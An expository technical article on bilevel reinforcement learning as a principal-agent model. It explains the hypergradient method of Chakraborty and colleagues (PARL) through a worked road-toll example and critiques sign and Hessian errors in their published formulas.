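# Bilevel reinforcement learning as a principal-agent model of policy alignment

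## Background: reinforcement learning, two-level optimisation and the principal-agent problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An agent can do this well and still harm people whom the reward leaves out. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to reach its destination as quickly as possible and neglects safety. Its objective leaves out the people it hits, so more training will not help them unless somebody changes the reward.

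Bilevel reinforcement learning treats changing the reward as an optimisation problem of its own. A designer, the principal, sets some parameters of the reward, such as a tax rate or the position of a goal. The agent learns the best policy under that reward. The principal then scores the resulting behaviour by a different objective, such as social welfare or energy use, and adjusts the parameters.

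### Markov decision processes and policy gradients

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent's policy, π(a | s; θ), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning adjusts the parameters θ, which in a large system are the weights of a neural network.

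Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability is

ρ(τ; θ) = ρ(s₀) · Πₕ π(aₕ | sₕ; θ) · P(sₕ₊₁ | sₕ, aₕ),

where ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and every later step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment. Write R(τ) = Σₕ γʰ r(sₕ, aₕ) for the discounted reward along the trajectory. The value function V(θ) is the average of R(τ) over the trajectories that the policy produces from a given starting state, and the agent's problem is to find the θ that makes it largest.

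Much of the theory uses a softmax policy, which in its simplest form has one parameter θ(s, a) for each state and action and sets π(a | s; θ) equal to exp θ(s, a) divided by the sum of exp θ(s, a′) over all actions a′. Every action keeps some probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with θ, so the agent can improve by following a gradient:

∇V(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ; θ) ].

This policy gradient formula works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the derivative of an average into another average, which the agent can estimate by running its policy. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out and the agent need not know them. For example, in a single state with two equally likely actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives ½ × 1 × (1 − ½) = ¼ for the parameter of the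 better action and −¼ for the other, so a step along the gradient makes the better action more likely.

### The principal-agent problem in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem between people since the 1970s, in which one party, the principal, depends on the actions of another, the agent, who wants something different. Ross (1973) studied fee schedules (rules for dividing a payoff) that give both parties the same attitude to risk, so that an agent who chooses for itself also chooses well for the principal. Harris and Raviv (1979) described a more ordinary source of conflict, in which the agent would prefer to work less, while the principal does not care how hard the agent works as long as the principal's share of the payoff stays the same.

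Differing interests would be fairly easy to handle if the principal could see everything. The Nobel Prize (2018) organisation's popular account of contract theory illustrates this with insurance. Fully insured people may become careless. An insurer who could observe every careless act could cover true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness. Insurers cannot observe this, so they use deductibles. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action.

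*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) restates the classic model of the principal-agent problem. The agent chooses an action a at a cost c(a), and the action makes some outcomes more likely than others. The principal sees only the outcome o and pays the agent b(o), which cannot be negative (limited liability). The agent knows the payments and chooses the action that maximises its expected payment minus its cost. The principal chooses the payments that maximise the expected value of the outcome minus the payment, given how the agent will respond.

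One state of an example in their paper shows how much the principal loses by not seeing the agent's action. The agent can take a costly action, which costs it 0.8 and leads to the good outcome with probability 0.9, or a free action, which leads to the good outcome with probability 0.1. The good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal and the bad one nothing. Without payments, the agent takes the free action and the principal expects about 0.16. A payment of 1 for the good outcome is just enough to induce the costly action, because that action raises the agent's expected payment by 0.8, exactly its cost. The principal then expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. A principal who could see the action would pay 0.8 for it directly and expect to keep 0.6, which is 0.1 more.

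In the principal-agent problem, the agent may also have hidden information, meaning facts about itself that the principal doesn't know, such as how much it dislikes the work or how carefully it drives. The agent can refuse the contract too, and will refuse one that leaves it worse off than walking away.

### Leaders, followers and what the model leaves out

These problems have the same order of moves as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move, anticipating that a follower will observe it and play a best response. Mathematically, this is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem as its constraint. The leader chooses x to maximise F(x, y), where y maximises g(x, y) for that x. In the reinforcement-learning version, x is the vector of reward parameters, ν, and y is θ*(ν), the policy parameters that are best for the agent under ν. The principal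 cannot hold y fixed while varying x, because y depends on x. For example, a government that raises income tax will get its revenue forecast wrong if it assumes that people will work the same hours.

The principal's objective often concerns an externality, an effect of the agent's actions that the agent's own reward does not include. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, describe the external costs and benefits of a self-interested agent's actions, which they say call for regulation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Agent Policy with Principal Interests*, use the word more loosely, for almost any broader objective. One of their examples is a robot arm's energy use, which an economist would call an externality only if someone outside the arrangement bore the cost.

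The reinforcement-learning model keeps the differing interests and the leader who moves first, but usually drops the other features of the principal-agent problem. It has no hidden information, because the principal either writes the agent's reward or knows it. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (2019), for example, defines bilevel programming with a leader who has complete knowledge of the follower. There are usually no hidden actions either, because the principal scores whole trajectories, including the actions. The agent also has no right to refuse, and the principal need not give anything up to change the agent's reward.

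Ivanov and colleagues argue that methods that adjust agents' rewards typically assume central control over every agent's training and overlook the cost of intervening. How much this objection matters depends on the agent. A company that trains its own robot controls the training, and the reward is a number in its computers, whereas a government that taxes households controls only a few tax rates, and the households may move away.

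Some papers restore the missing features. Ivanov and colleagues hide the agent's actions from the principal in an MDP. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) does the same, and its principal's reward depends only on the current state and the next one. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* lets the leader start without knowing the follower's reward. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which the principal chooses the policy for both parties but the agent can refuse to continue at any time.

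### Ties, randomness and the PL condition

A best response need not be unique, which causes problems for gradient-based methods. In a small example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's preferred route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal, while another route is worth 7 and 3.5. A bonus of 0.99 on the other route changes nothing. A bonus of 1 makes the agent indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the principal's favour, the principal's payoff jumps from 2 to 3.5. The payoff is flat on either side of the jump, so its gradient there is zero and gives the principal no information about how to change the bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues conclude that the conventional bilevel tools do not apply to their problem. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead look for rewards that still work when the principal is unsure how the agent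 breaks ties.

Entropy regularisation removes the jump by adding a term that rewards randomness, with weight κ, to the agent's objective. The agent's best policy is then unique and has a softmax form: the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/κ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and behaving optimally afterwards. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the two routes above are the only ones. The agent now takes the second route with probability 0.27 if the bonus is 0.9, 0.5 if it is 1, and 0.73 if it is 1.1. The principal's payoff rises smoothly with the bonus, so gradient methods can optimise it.

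In slides for their work on model design, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021) interpret the added randomness as bounded rationality, the tendency of real decision-makers to choose imperfectly. The randomness reduces accuracy because the principal is now designing for an agent slightly different from the original, and the difference grows with κ. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore begin with strong regularisation, where the problem is smooth, and weaken it as the design improves.

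Smoothness still does not guarantee that the agent finds its best policy. V(θ) is in general not concave, so gradient steps could stall at a stationary point, a place where the gradient is zero, well short of the optimum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules this out. It requires that for some fixed μ > 0 and every θ

½ ‖∇V(θ)‖² ≥ μ (V* − V(θ)),

where V* is the best attainable value. Where the gradient vanishes, the gap to the optimum must vanish too. The condition also gives a speed. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size 1/L closes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap. With μ/L equal to 0.1, fifty steps leave about half a percent of the gap that was there at the start. The landscape may be as crooked as it likes, provided that it has no flat places below the summit. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the condition for the agent's value function; they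 do not derive it from the MDP.

### From policy teaching to PARL

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, add incentives to an MDP. An "interested party", such as a teacher with gold stars to give out, attaches bonuses to states, and the agent plans for its own reward plus the bonuses. The interested party chooses the bonuses so that the agent follows the policy most valuable to the interested party. Bonuses cannot be negative, and their expected total cannot exceed a budget.

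Zhang and Parkes proved this problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time as instances grow. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into an MDP in which carrying an item lowers the agent's reward but benefits the interested party. The interested party has a limited budget and must choose which items to reward the agent for carrying. Their exact method, a mixed integer program, solved instances with 20 states and 5 actions.

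In this early version, unlike most later ones, the interested party does not know the agent's reward function. In each round, it guesses one that fits the agent's behaviour so far, offers the bonuses that would be best if the guess were right, observes what the agent does, and discards every reward function that the new behaviour contradicts. In the experiments, the procedure settled after very few rounds.

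Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, addressed the easier problem of inducing one policy chosen in advance, which a linear program can solve when the agent's reward is known. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, then extended the approach from bonuses to any limited change in the agent's environment, such as a new website layout or an obstacle in a robot's path. They also listed three ways their setting differs from principal-agent theory: the interested party can mostly observe the agent's decisions, interacts with the agent repeatedly, and can change things other than money.

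Chen and colleagues introduced the two-level form in 2022. Their designer predicts the agent's reaction by solving the MDP, updates the parameters of the reward or of the transitions, and repeats. They tested the scheme on models from economics and robotics. In *Aligning Agent Policy with Principal Interests*, Chakraborty and colleagues claim that no earlier formulation puts policy optimisation in an MDP at the lower level and an expected score over the resulting trajectories at the upper. Given the 2022 work, this claim is hard to accept as it stands. Their reference list omits that paper, and the slides by Chen and colleagues include a case in which the designer's objective is a total reward. The new contribution in 2023 seems to be only a gradient for the principal that works with a policy in general parameters θ and with sampled trajectories.

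That formulation has appeared under several titles. Chakraborty and colleagues presented it in July 2023 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and one index of the workshop's papers lists it as *Principal-Driven Reward Design and Agent Policy Alignment via Bilevel-RL* (2023). On 3 August they posted it as a preprint, *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities* (2023), with almost the same abstract and the same three applications: robotic manipulation, household taxes and robot navigation. They revised the preprint in October 2023 and April 2024, by which time it had become *PARL*, a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They renamed the algorithm from PPA-BRL to A-PARL but kept its structure. The main application became learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of trajectories and the principal looks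 for a reward that predicts their choices. The experiments moved from a small grid world to simulated robots.

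## The two-level problem, with a road toll as example

A principal who sets an agent's reward has to predict what the agent will learn from it. Chakraborty and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

maximise G(ν, θ*(ν)) over ν,

where θ*(ν) is the θ that maximises E[ Σₕ γʰ r_ν(sₕ, aₕ) ].

The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning under the reward r_ν, and the upper level is the principal's choice of ν.

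Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the best response is unique, so G has a single value at each ν. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024), Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues ensure uniqueness with entropy regularisation.

### The principal's objective

The objective has two parts:

G(ν, θ*(ν)) = E[ U_ν(τ) ] + Z(ν), with τ drawn from ρ(τ; θ*(ν)).

U_ν(τ) is the principal's score for a trajectory, and the expectation averages it over the trajectories that the best-response policy produces. The principal need not discount later steps the way the agent does, and may score a longer or shorter stretch of behaviour than the agent plans for.

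Z(ν) depends only on the reward parameters, not on the agent's behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues describe it as a regulariser, which keeps the parameters away from extreme values, or as a prior, which expresses a belief about plausible values before any data arrive. It can also represent a penalty, in which case it enters with a minus sign. In an example from *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024), a designer trains a robot with a modified goal and incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance between that goal and the original one. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) has a similar penalty, which the designer keeps low by staying close to the original reward function.

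### A toll on a fast road

In an invented example, a driver chooses between a fast road through a residential area and a ring road around it. The fast road is worth 1 to the driver and the ring road 0. Each trip on the fast road reduces the residents' welfare by 2 through noise and danger. The city, as principal, can charge a toll ν on the fast road. Running the toll costs 0.05ν² per journey, whichever road the driver takes, because a higher toll needs more enforcement.

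As an MDP, this has one state, two actions and one step. The driver's reward is 1 − ν on the fast road and 0 on the ring road. With entropy regularisation of weight 1 (a "temperature" of 1), the softmax formula gives the probability that the driver takes the fast road:

p = exp(1 − ν) / (exp(1 − ν) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(ν − 1)).

If the policy has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of taking the fast road, then the best response is θ*(ν) = 1 − ν.

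The city counts everyone's gains and losses, including the driver's. On a fast trip the driver gains 1 and pays ν, the city receives ν, and the residents lose 2. The toll payment only moves money from one party to another, so it cancels, and U is 1 − 2 = −1. On the ring road U is 0. The expected utility is therefore −p, Z(ν) is −0.05ν², and

G = −p − 0.05ν².

| Toll ν | Probability of the fast road, p | Running cost | G |
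|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| 1.98 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.85 |

The best toll is about 1.98. Raising the toll reduces harm by more than it increases running costs only until the toll reaches that level.

This toll is close to the residents' loss of 2 only because of the running cost chosen for this example, so it does not show that a toll should always equal the harm. If the cost were 0.01ν², the best toll would be about 3.5, and if it were 0.1ν², about 1.23. If the toll cost nothing to run, there would be no best toll, because every increase would prevent a few more fast trips, each of which is a net loss of 1.

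A different principal would choose a different toll for the same driver. Suppose a private company runs the road at the same cost, keeps the tolls and ignores the residents. It values each fast trip at the toll ν, so it maximises νp − 0.05ν². Its best toll is about 1.26, at which 44 percent of journeys use the fast road. The payment no longer cancels, because the company counts the toll it receives but not the driver's loss from paying it. Contracts have the same structure, except that the principal pays the agent. In the version in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*, the payment raises the agent's objective and lowers the principal's.

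U also needs its subscript ν because a higher toll changes what each fast trip is worth to the company, not just the number of trips. In their 2023 workshop paper, Chakraborty and colleagues wrote U(τ) without ν, although the welfare score in their tax example contains the tax rates. The 2024 version includes the subscript.

### Data that depend on the principal's choice

Ordinary stochastic bilevel optimisation also averages over random data at the upper level, but the data come from a fixed source. Suppose an engineer is deciding how strongly to penalise large weights in an image classifier. The lower level trains the weights under that penalty, and the upper level counts the classifier's errors on a separate set of photographs. The photographs stay the same whatever weights the training produces. Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, gave algorithms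 with proven convergence rates for bilevel problems whose lower-level objective is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Chakraborty and colleagues build on Ghadimi and Wang's algorithm but point out that the data in the standard problem come from a fixed source. Operations researchers often make a similar assumption about randomness at the lower level. In *Risk-Averse Models in Bilevel Stochastic Linear Programming* (2019), for example, the follower's problem includes a random vector whose distribution does not depend on the leader's decision.

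In bilevel reinforcement learning, the principal's data are trajectories, and their distribution changes whenever ν does. Suppose the city has records of journeys from before the toll, when 73 percent used the fast road. If it uses them to score a toll of 2, it gets −0.73 − 0.20 = −0.93 per journey. Any toll scored this way looks worse than no toll, because the old records don't show drivers leaving the fast road in response. The correct figure for a toll of 2 is −0.27 − 0.20 = −0.47, because only 27 percent of journeys would use the fast road.

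Collecting new records after each change doesn't solve the problem if the city treats each new batch as fixed. Suppose it starts with a toll of 2, records the trips and looks for the toll that scores best on those records. It will choose zero, because the recorded trips stay the same and only the running cost varies. It would choose zero from any other starting toll too.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same difficulty in predictive models. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to a loan applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They distinguish two kinds of solution. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, with those data held fixed. A performatively optimal model gives the best result when its effect on the data is also taken into account.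 In the toll example, the stable toll is 0 and the optimal toll is 1.98.

Even an exactly correct forecast can be suboptimal. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. With one choice of numbers in their formula, a forecast of 75 percent heads produces a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it. A forecast of 83 percent produces a coin that lands heads only 77 percent of the time, but has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

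Retraining on fresh data is the usual response to such shifts, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that each new model can change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss, retraining converges to a stable point and that stable and optimal points lie near each other. The bound on the distance between them grows with how strongly the data respond to the model, so it gives little assurance to a principal, who changes the reward in order to change behaviour.

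*Bilevel Optimization with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Lu, 2023) extended the idea to two-level problems in which the data at each level depend on the choice made at the other. Chakraborty and colleagues call it the only exception to the standard setting they contrast with their own. Lu assumes strongly convex losses at both levels and looks for stable points. Chakraborty and colleagues instead follow the gradient of G, including the effect of the agent's response, so their method would raise the toll from zero.

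The general idea is older than either paper. *Lipschitz continuity of expected value under decision-dependent uncertainty with moving support* (2025) traces work on decision-dependent distributions back to the 1990s. It also describes a leader facing a follower whose response is random. The leader's decision affects the probability of each response, just as the toll affects the probability of each choice the driver might make.

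What the principal knows also affects how much the dependence matters. A principal who knew the probability of every trajectory could compute the expectation as a sum, Σ U_ν(τ) ρ(τ; θ). The sum is an ordinary function of ν and θ, so the bilevel problem would be deterministic, though its lower level would generally not be strongly convex. The toll example is this simple because p has a formula. The difficulty arises when the principal has to estimate the sum from samples. Chakraborty and colleagues leave this estimation out of their convergence analysis by assuming access to the exact averages.

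### Setting the agent's reward equal to U

If the principal writes the agent's reward, the best choice under some conditions is to make it equal to U. Suppose that the reward can be any function, changing it costs nothing, the principal knows U, and the agent has no interests of its own and always finds the best policy. An agent rewarded with U then achieves the highest expected U that any policy can achieve, so no other reward can do better. The principal has nothing left to optimise, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty* (Burtscheidt, 2019) describes a similar reduction in an older class of problems, which become standard single-level stochastic problems if the leader and the follower have the same objective.

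Two levels become useful when one of these conditions fails. Often the principal can choose only from a restricted family of rewards. If fast trips disturb residents at night but harm nobody during the day, a city whose toll cannot vary by the hour has to weigh the useful daytime trips it discourages against the harmful night trips it lets through. The form of the reward can also restrict the principal. An MDP reward r(s, a) scores one step at a time, whereas U scores a whole trajectory and may depend on something the agent's states do not record. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for a designer who observes more than the agent.

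A reward that copies U at every step can still lead to the wrong policy if the agent discounts the future and the principal does not. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 2 that arrives three steps after the action counts as 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 when the agent chooses. The principal would have to set the penalty at 2.74 for it to count as 2.

The agent may also have interests that the principal cannot remove. Ben-Porat and colleagues give the example of a navigation app whose operator wants users to explore little-used roads or drive past advertisers, while the users want to arrive quickly. The operator can offer coupons, but these only add to the users' existing reasons for choosing a route. Thoma and colleagues likewise model each agent's total reward as its own reward plus a bonus from the principal, and allow the agents to differ.

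A principal may be able to set an agent's reward equal to U even when the agent has interests of its own, by offsetting those interests. With a toll of 2, the driver's reward for a fast trip is 1 − 2 = −1, which equals the city's U. The city doesn't need to know how much the driver gains, because U already includes that gain and the toll only has to cover the harm to others. A residents' association that ignored the driver's gain would have a U of −2 for each fast trip. It would need a toll of 3, and to calculate that it would have to know that the fast road was worth 1 to the driver. If drivers gained different amounts, it would need a different toll for each of them.

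Another reason to depart from U is that incentives can be costly. If the running cost is 0.1ν², a toll of 2 gives a G of −0.67, while the best toll, 1.23, gives −0.59. The city therefore does better when the driver's reward understates the harm. How the principal counts the cost also matters. In the main model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, the budget limits the total bonuses offered, including any the agent never collects, though they also discuss a budget for the bonuses it receives. The toll's running cost is of the first kind, because a toll high enough to deter everyone still needs cameras even though it collects no money.

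Sometimes the principal doesn't know U well enough to write it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, a reward function that only approximates them. A two-level method can help if the principal can still judge behaviour after seeing it. For example, a city may have no formula for nuisance, but it can ask residents how they slept during a month-long toll trial. If the city cannot judge the results either, it cannot estimate G and has no basis for changing the toll.

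Finally, the principal may know U exactly, but the agent may find it hard to learn from. In a maze with 20 junctions, two ways to turn at each, and a reward only for getting every turn right, an agent that turns at random will succeed about once in a million attempts and learn nothing until then. It would learn much faster with a reward for each correct turn. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat the choice of such a reward as an optimisation problem for the designer, and claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of a limited agent. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call this the optimal reward problem, in which the designer judges the agent by one reward function and may build a different one into it. According to Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), a different reward can help overcome computational limits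 that prevent perfect planning.

This last reason does not fit the two-level problem as Chakraborty and colleagues state it. Their G uses θ*(ν), the policy of an agent that has already found its optimum, so the agent has no difficulty learning from any reward. To include agents that learn slowly or plan badly, the principal would have to score the policy the agent actually reaches.

Entropy regularisation makes the driver mildly imperfect again. With a toll of 2, the driver's reward is the city's U, yet the driver still takes the fast road on 27 percent of journeys. If the running cost is only 0.01ν², the city does better with a toll of 3.5, which overstates the harm but raises G from −0.31 to −0.20. The higher toll makes sense if the driver's randomness is error, but less so if it reflects reasons that the model leaves out, such as a trip to hospital. Some fast trips are then worth much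 more than 1, and a high toll prevents trips worth making. Adding the driver's entropy term to U is one way to allow for such reasons, and the best toll is then exactly 2 if the toll also costs nothing to run.

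## How the principal computes the agent's response to a change in reward

The best toll in the example came from a formula for the driver's behaviour. A city without such a formula could raise the toll slightly, wait for drivers to adapt and see whether G had risen. This works for a single toll, but a reward with a thousand parameters would need a thousand trials for every adjustment, and the agent would have to learn a new policy in each. Chakraborty and colleagues instead calculate the hypergradient, the gradient of G with respect to ν, from one trained agent.

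### How the trajectories shift with the reward

Written as a sum over trajectories, the principal's objective is

G = Σ U_ν(τ) ρ(τ; θ*(ν)) + Z(ν).

A change in ν can alter the scores U_ν, the probabilities ρ and the cost Z. Its effect through the probabilities is the sum of U_ν(τ) ∇νρ(τ; θ*(ν)) over all trajectories. The principal cannot estimate this sum directly by sampling, because ∇νρ is not a probability. The trick behind the policy gradient formula helps again: replacing ∇νρ with ρ ∇ν log ρ turns the sum into an average over trajectories. The logarithm also splits ρ into separate terms for the starting state, the policy and the transitions, and only the policy terms depend on ν. The result is

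∇νG = E[ U_ν(τ) · Σₕ ∇ν log π(aₕ | sₕ; θ*(ν)) ] + E[ ∇νU_ν(τ) ] + ∇νZ(ν).

The first average is the response term, which measures how the score changes because the agent behaves differently. The second is the direct effect of ν on the scores when behaviour is unchanged. The transition probabilities drop out, as they do in the agent's policy gradient. They would remain if ν also changed the environment, as it can in the model design of Chen and colleagues.

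The 2023 version of the formula has no direct-effect term, because U does not contain ν there. At a toll of zero, the private road company earns nothing on any trip, so the response term is zero. The whole gradient, 0.731, comes from the direct effect, because a small toll brings in money on the 73 percent of journeys that use the fast road. Under the 2023 formula, the gradient would be zero and the company would never start charging.

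An ordinary policy gradient uses ∇θ log π, the change in an action's log-probability when the agent's parameters move. The response term instead contains ∇ν log π(a | s; θ*(ν)), the change in that log-probability when the principal changes the reward and the agent learns a new best policy. In the workshop version, Chakraborty and colleagues call this quantity the coupled score function and claim that, to their knowledge, it had not appeared in reinforcement learning before.

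By the chain rule, it equals (dθ*/dν) ∇θ log π, with the second factor evaluated at θ*. The matrix dθ*/dν has one row for each reward parameter and one column for each policy parameter. It is the same for every trajectory, so it comes outside the average, and the response term becomes

(dθ*/dν) · g, where g = E[ U_ν(τ) · Σₕ ∇θ log π(aₕ | sₕ; θ*) ].

The vector g is an ordinary policy gradient, with the principal's score in place of the agent's reward. If the principal could set the agent's policy parameters θ directly, it would move them along g. But it can only set ν, so it also needs dθ*/dν.

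### The derivative of the best response

At its best response, the agent cannot gain from a small change of policy, so the slope of its value function is zero:

∇θV(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0.

This holds for every ν, so the derivative of the left side in ν must be zero as well. A change in ν affects the slope directly, by changing the reward, and indirectly, by changing θ*. The two effects have to cancel:

V_νθ + (dθ*/dν) V_θθ = 0.

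V_νθ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, once in ν and once in θ. V_θθ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in θ. Solving for the response gives

dθ*/dν = −V_νθ (V_θθ)⁻¹.

The mixed derivative measures how much a change in reward shifts the gradient of the agent's value at its present policy. The Hessian measures how quickly that gradient returns to zero as the agent adjusts its policy. A small adjustment is enough if the agent's value falls off steeply around its optimum, but a nearly flat optimum requires a large one, so even a small change in reward can greatly alter the agent's behaviour.

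This step applies to bilevel problems in general, not just to reinforcement learning. The slides for *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* derive the same formula for the general case and list its requirements, which are a unique lower-level solution and an invertible Hessian.

### The toll again

With an entropy weight of 1, the driver maximises

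V = p(1 − ν) − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where θ is the log-odds of taking the fast road. The slope in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − ν − θ), which is zero at θ* = 1 − ν. At that point V_νθ and V_θθ both equal −p(1 − p), so the formula gives dθ*/dν = −1. Differentiating 1 − ν directly gives the same answer.

At a toll of zero, p is 0.731 and p(1 − p) is 0.197. A toll of 0.1 lowers the slope by 0.0197, and a fall of 0.1 in θ raises it by the same amount. The driver's log-odds therefore fall from 1 to 0.9, and the probability of taking the fast road falls from 0.731 to 0.711.

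For the city, U is −1 on the fast road and 0 on the ring road, so g = −p(1 − p). Multiplying by −1 gives a response term of p(1 − p). There is no direct effect, because the toll payment cancels out of U, and the running cost contributes −0.1ν:

dG/dν = p(1 − p) − 0.1ν.

The derivative of G with respect to the toll is 0.197 at a toll of zero and reaches zero at the best toll, 1.98. A toll of 0.1 should therefore raise G by about 0.0197, and the actual increase is 0.0196.

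The response depends heavily on the entropy weight κ. Since θ* = (1 − ν)/κ, the derivative dθ*/dν is −1/κ, so the log-odds respond ten times as strongly at κ = 0.1 as at κ = 1. With no entropy term, there is no finite θ* to differentiate. At any toll below 1, the driver gains by making the fast road a little more likely, so θ grows without limit. Chakraborty and colleagues have no entropy term in their objective, so their assumption of a unique best response fails here. They also assume that the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay away from zero.

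The simplest softmax policy also violates the second assumption. Adding the same number to θ(s, a) for every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so V is flat in that direction and V_θθ has no inverse. The toll example avoids this problem by using one parameter for two actions. A larger model could avoid it by fixing one parameter in each state at zero.

### Treating the trajectories as fixed data

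A principal that treats its recorded trajectories as fixed omits the response term and keeps only the direct effect and ∇νZ. For the city, this leaves −0.1ν, so repeated retraining brought its toll back to zero.

The road company makes the opposite mistake. Its full gradient is

p − νp(1 − p) − 0.1ν,

where the middle term is the revenue lost as drivers leave. Without that term, the company keeps raising the toll until p equals 0.1ν, even if it collects fresh records after every change. It stops at a toll of about 2.24, with 22 percent of journeys on the fast road and a profit of 0.25 per journey. The best toll, 1.26, yields 0.47.

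The principal can drop the response term without harm if it and the agent want the same thing. When U is the agent's own objective, g is the slope of that objective at its maximum, which is zero. In the toll example, if the city adds the driver's entropy term to U, the driver's objective matches the city's at a toll of 2. Then g is zero, and the only remaining reason to change the toll is its running cost.

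A common way of learning from human feedback alternates between training an agent on the current reward and refitting the reward to people's comparisons of the agent's trajectories. The slides for *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* compare this reward update with the full hypergradient, which has an extra term for how changing the reward changes which trajectories people will compare. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of earlier methods to the omission of this term.

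### The algorithm

PPA-BRL, the 2023 algorithm, and A-PARL, its 2024 version, replace the unknown best response with the policy that the agent reaches after K training steps. They start from some reward parameters ν₀ and policy parameters θ⁰, and repeat the following round T times:

1. Run the current policy under the current reward, collect N trajectories and estimate the policy gradient.
2. Move θ a small step along that gradient. Do steps 1 and 2 K times, ending at θᴷ.
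3. Calculate the hypergradient with θᴷ in place of θ*, both in the formula for dθ*/dν and in the distribution of the trajectories.
4. Move ν one small step in the direction that improves G.

Chakraborty and colleagues say they chose Ghadimi and Wang's basic method over more advanced ones to make the new features of the problem easier to see. The workshop paper also gives an idealised version, in which an oracle supplies θ*(ν) and only the reward step remains. In the toll example, this version moves from 0 to 0.98, 1.74, 1.96 and then 1.98 with a step size of 5.

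Anyone who implements the algorithm has to check the signs. The 2023 pseudocode subtracts the gradient at both levels, and Chakraborty and colleagues explain that they wrote it as if both parties were minimising. The 2024 pseudocode adds the gradient in the policy step but still subtracts it in the reward step, although the paper defines G as an objective to maximise. Implemented as written, the 2024 version would set the toll at −0.98 in its first step, so the city would pay drivers to use the residential road.

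The number of training steps K matters because the formula for dθ*/dν relies on the agent's slope being zero. If the principal applies it to an agent that has not finished learning, the estimated response can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Suppose there is no toll and the driver starts with log-odds of −1.5, taking the fast road on 18 percent of journeys, well below the optimal 73 percent. If the city applies the formula to this untrained driver, it gets a response of +1.7 instead of −1. It would conclude that a toll attracts drivers to the fast road and would lower the toll. After ten policy-gradient steps of size 1, the estimated response is −0.93 and the estimated gradient of G is 0.199, close to the true 0.197.

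### A missing term in the printed Hessian

To use the algorithm, the principal needs a formula for V_θθ that it can estimate from trajectories. Write S for the sum of ∇θ log π over the steps of a trajectory, and ∇S for the corresponding sum of second derivatives. The policy gradient is then E[R(τ) S]. When θ changes, S changes, and so does the distribution of trajectories over which the average runs. The product rule gives a term for each:

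V_θθ = E[ R(τ) · ( S Sᵀ + ∇S ) ].

S Sᵀ is the outer product of S with itself, the matrix of all products of two entries of S. Chakraborty and colleagues' formula has only ∇S in both the 2023 and 2024 versions. It leaves out the term that comes from the changing trajectories, the same kind of dependence that they criticise others for ignoring at the upper level.

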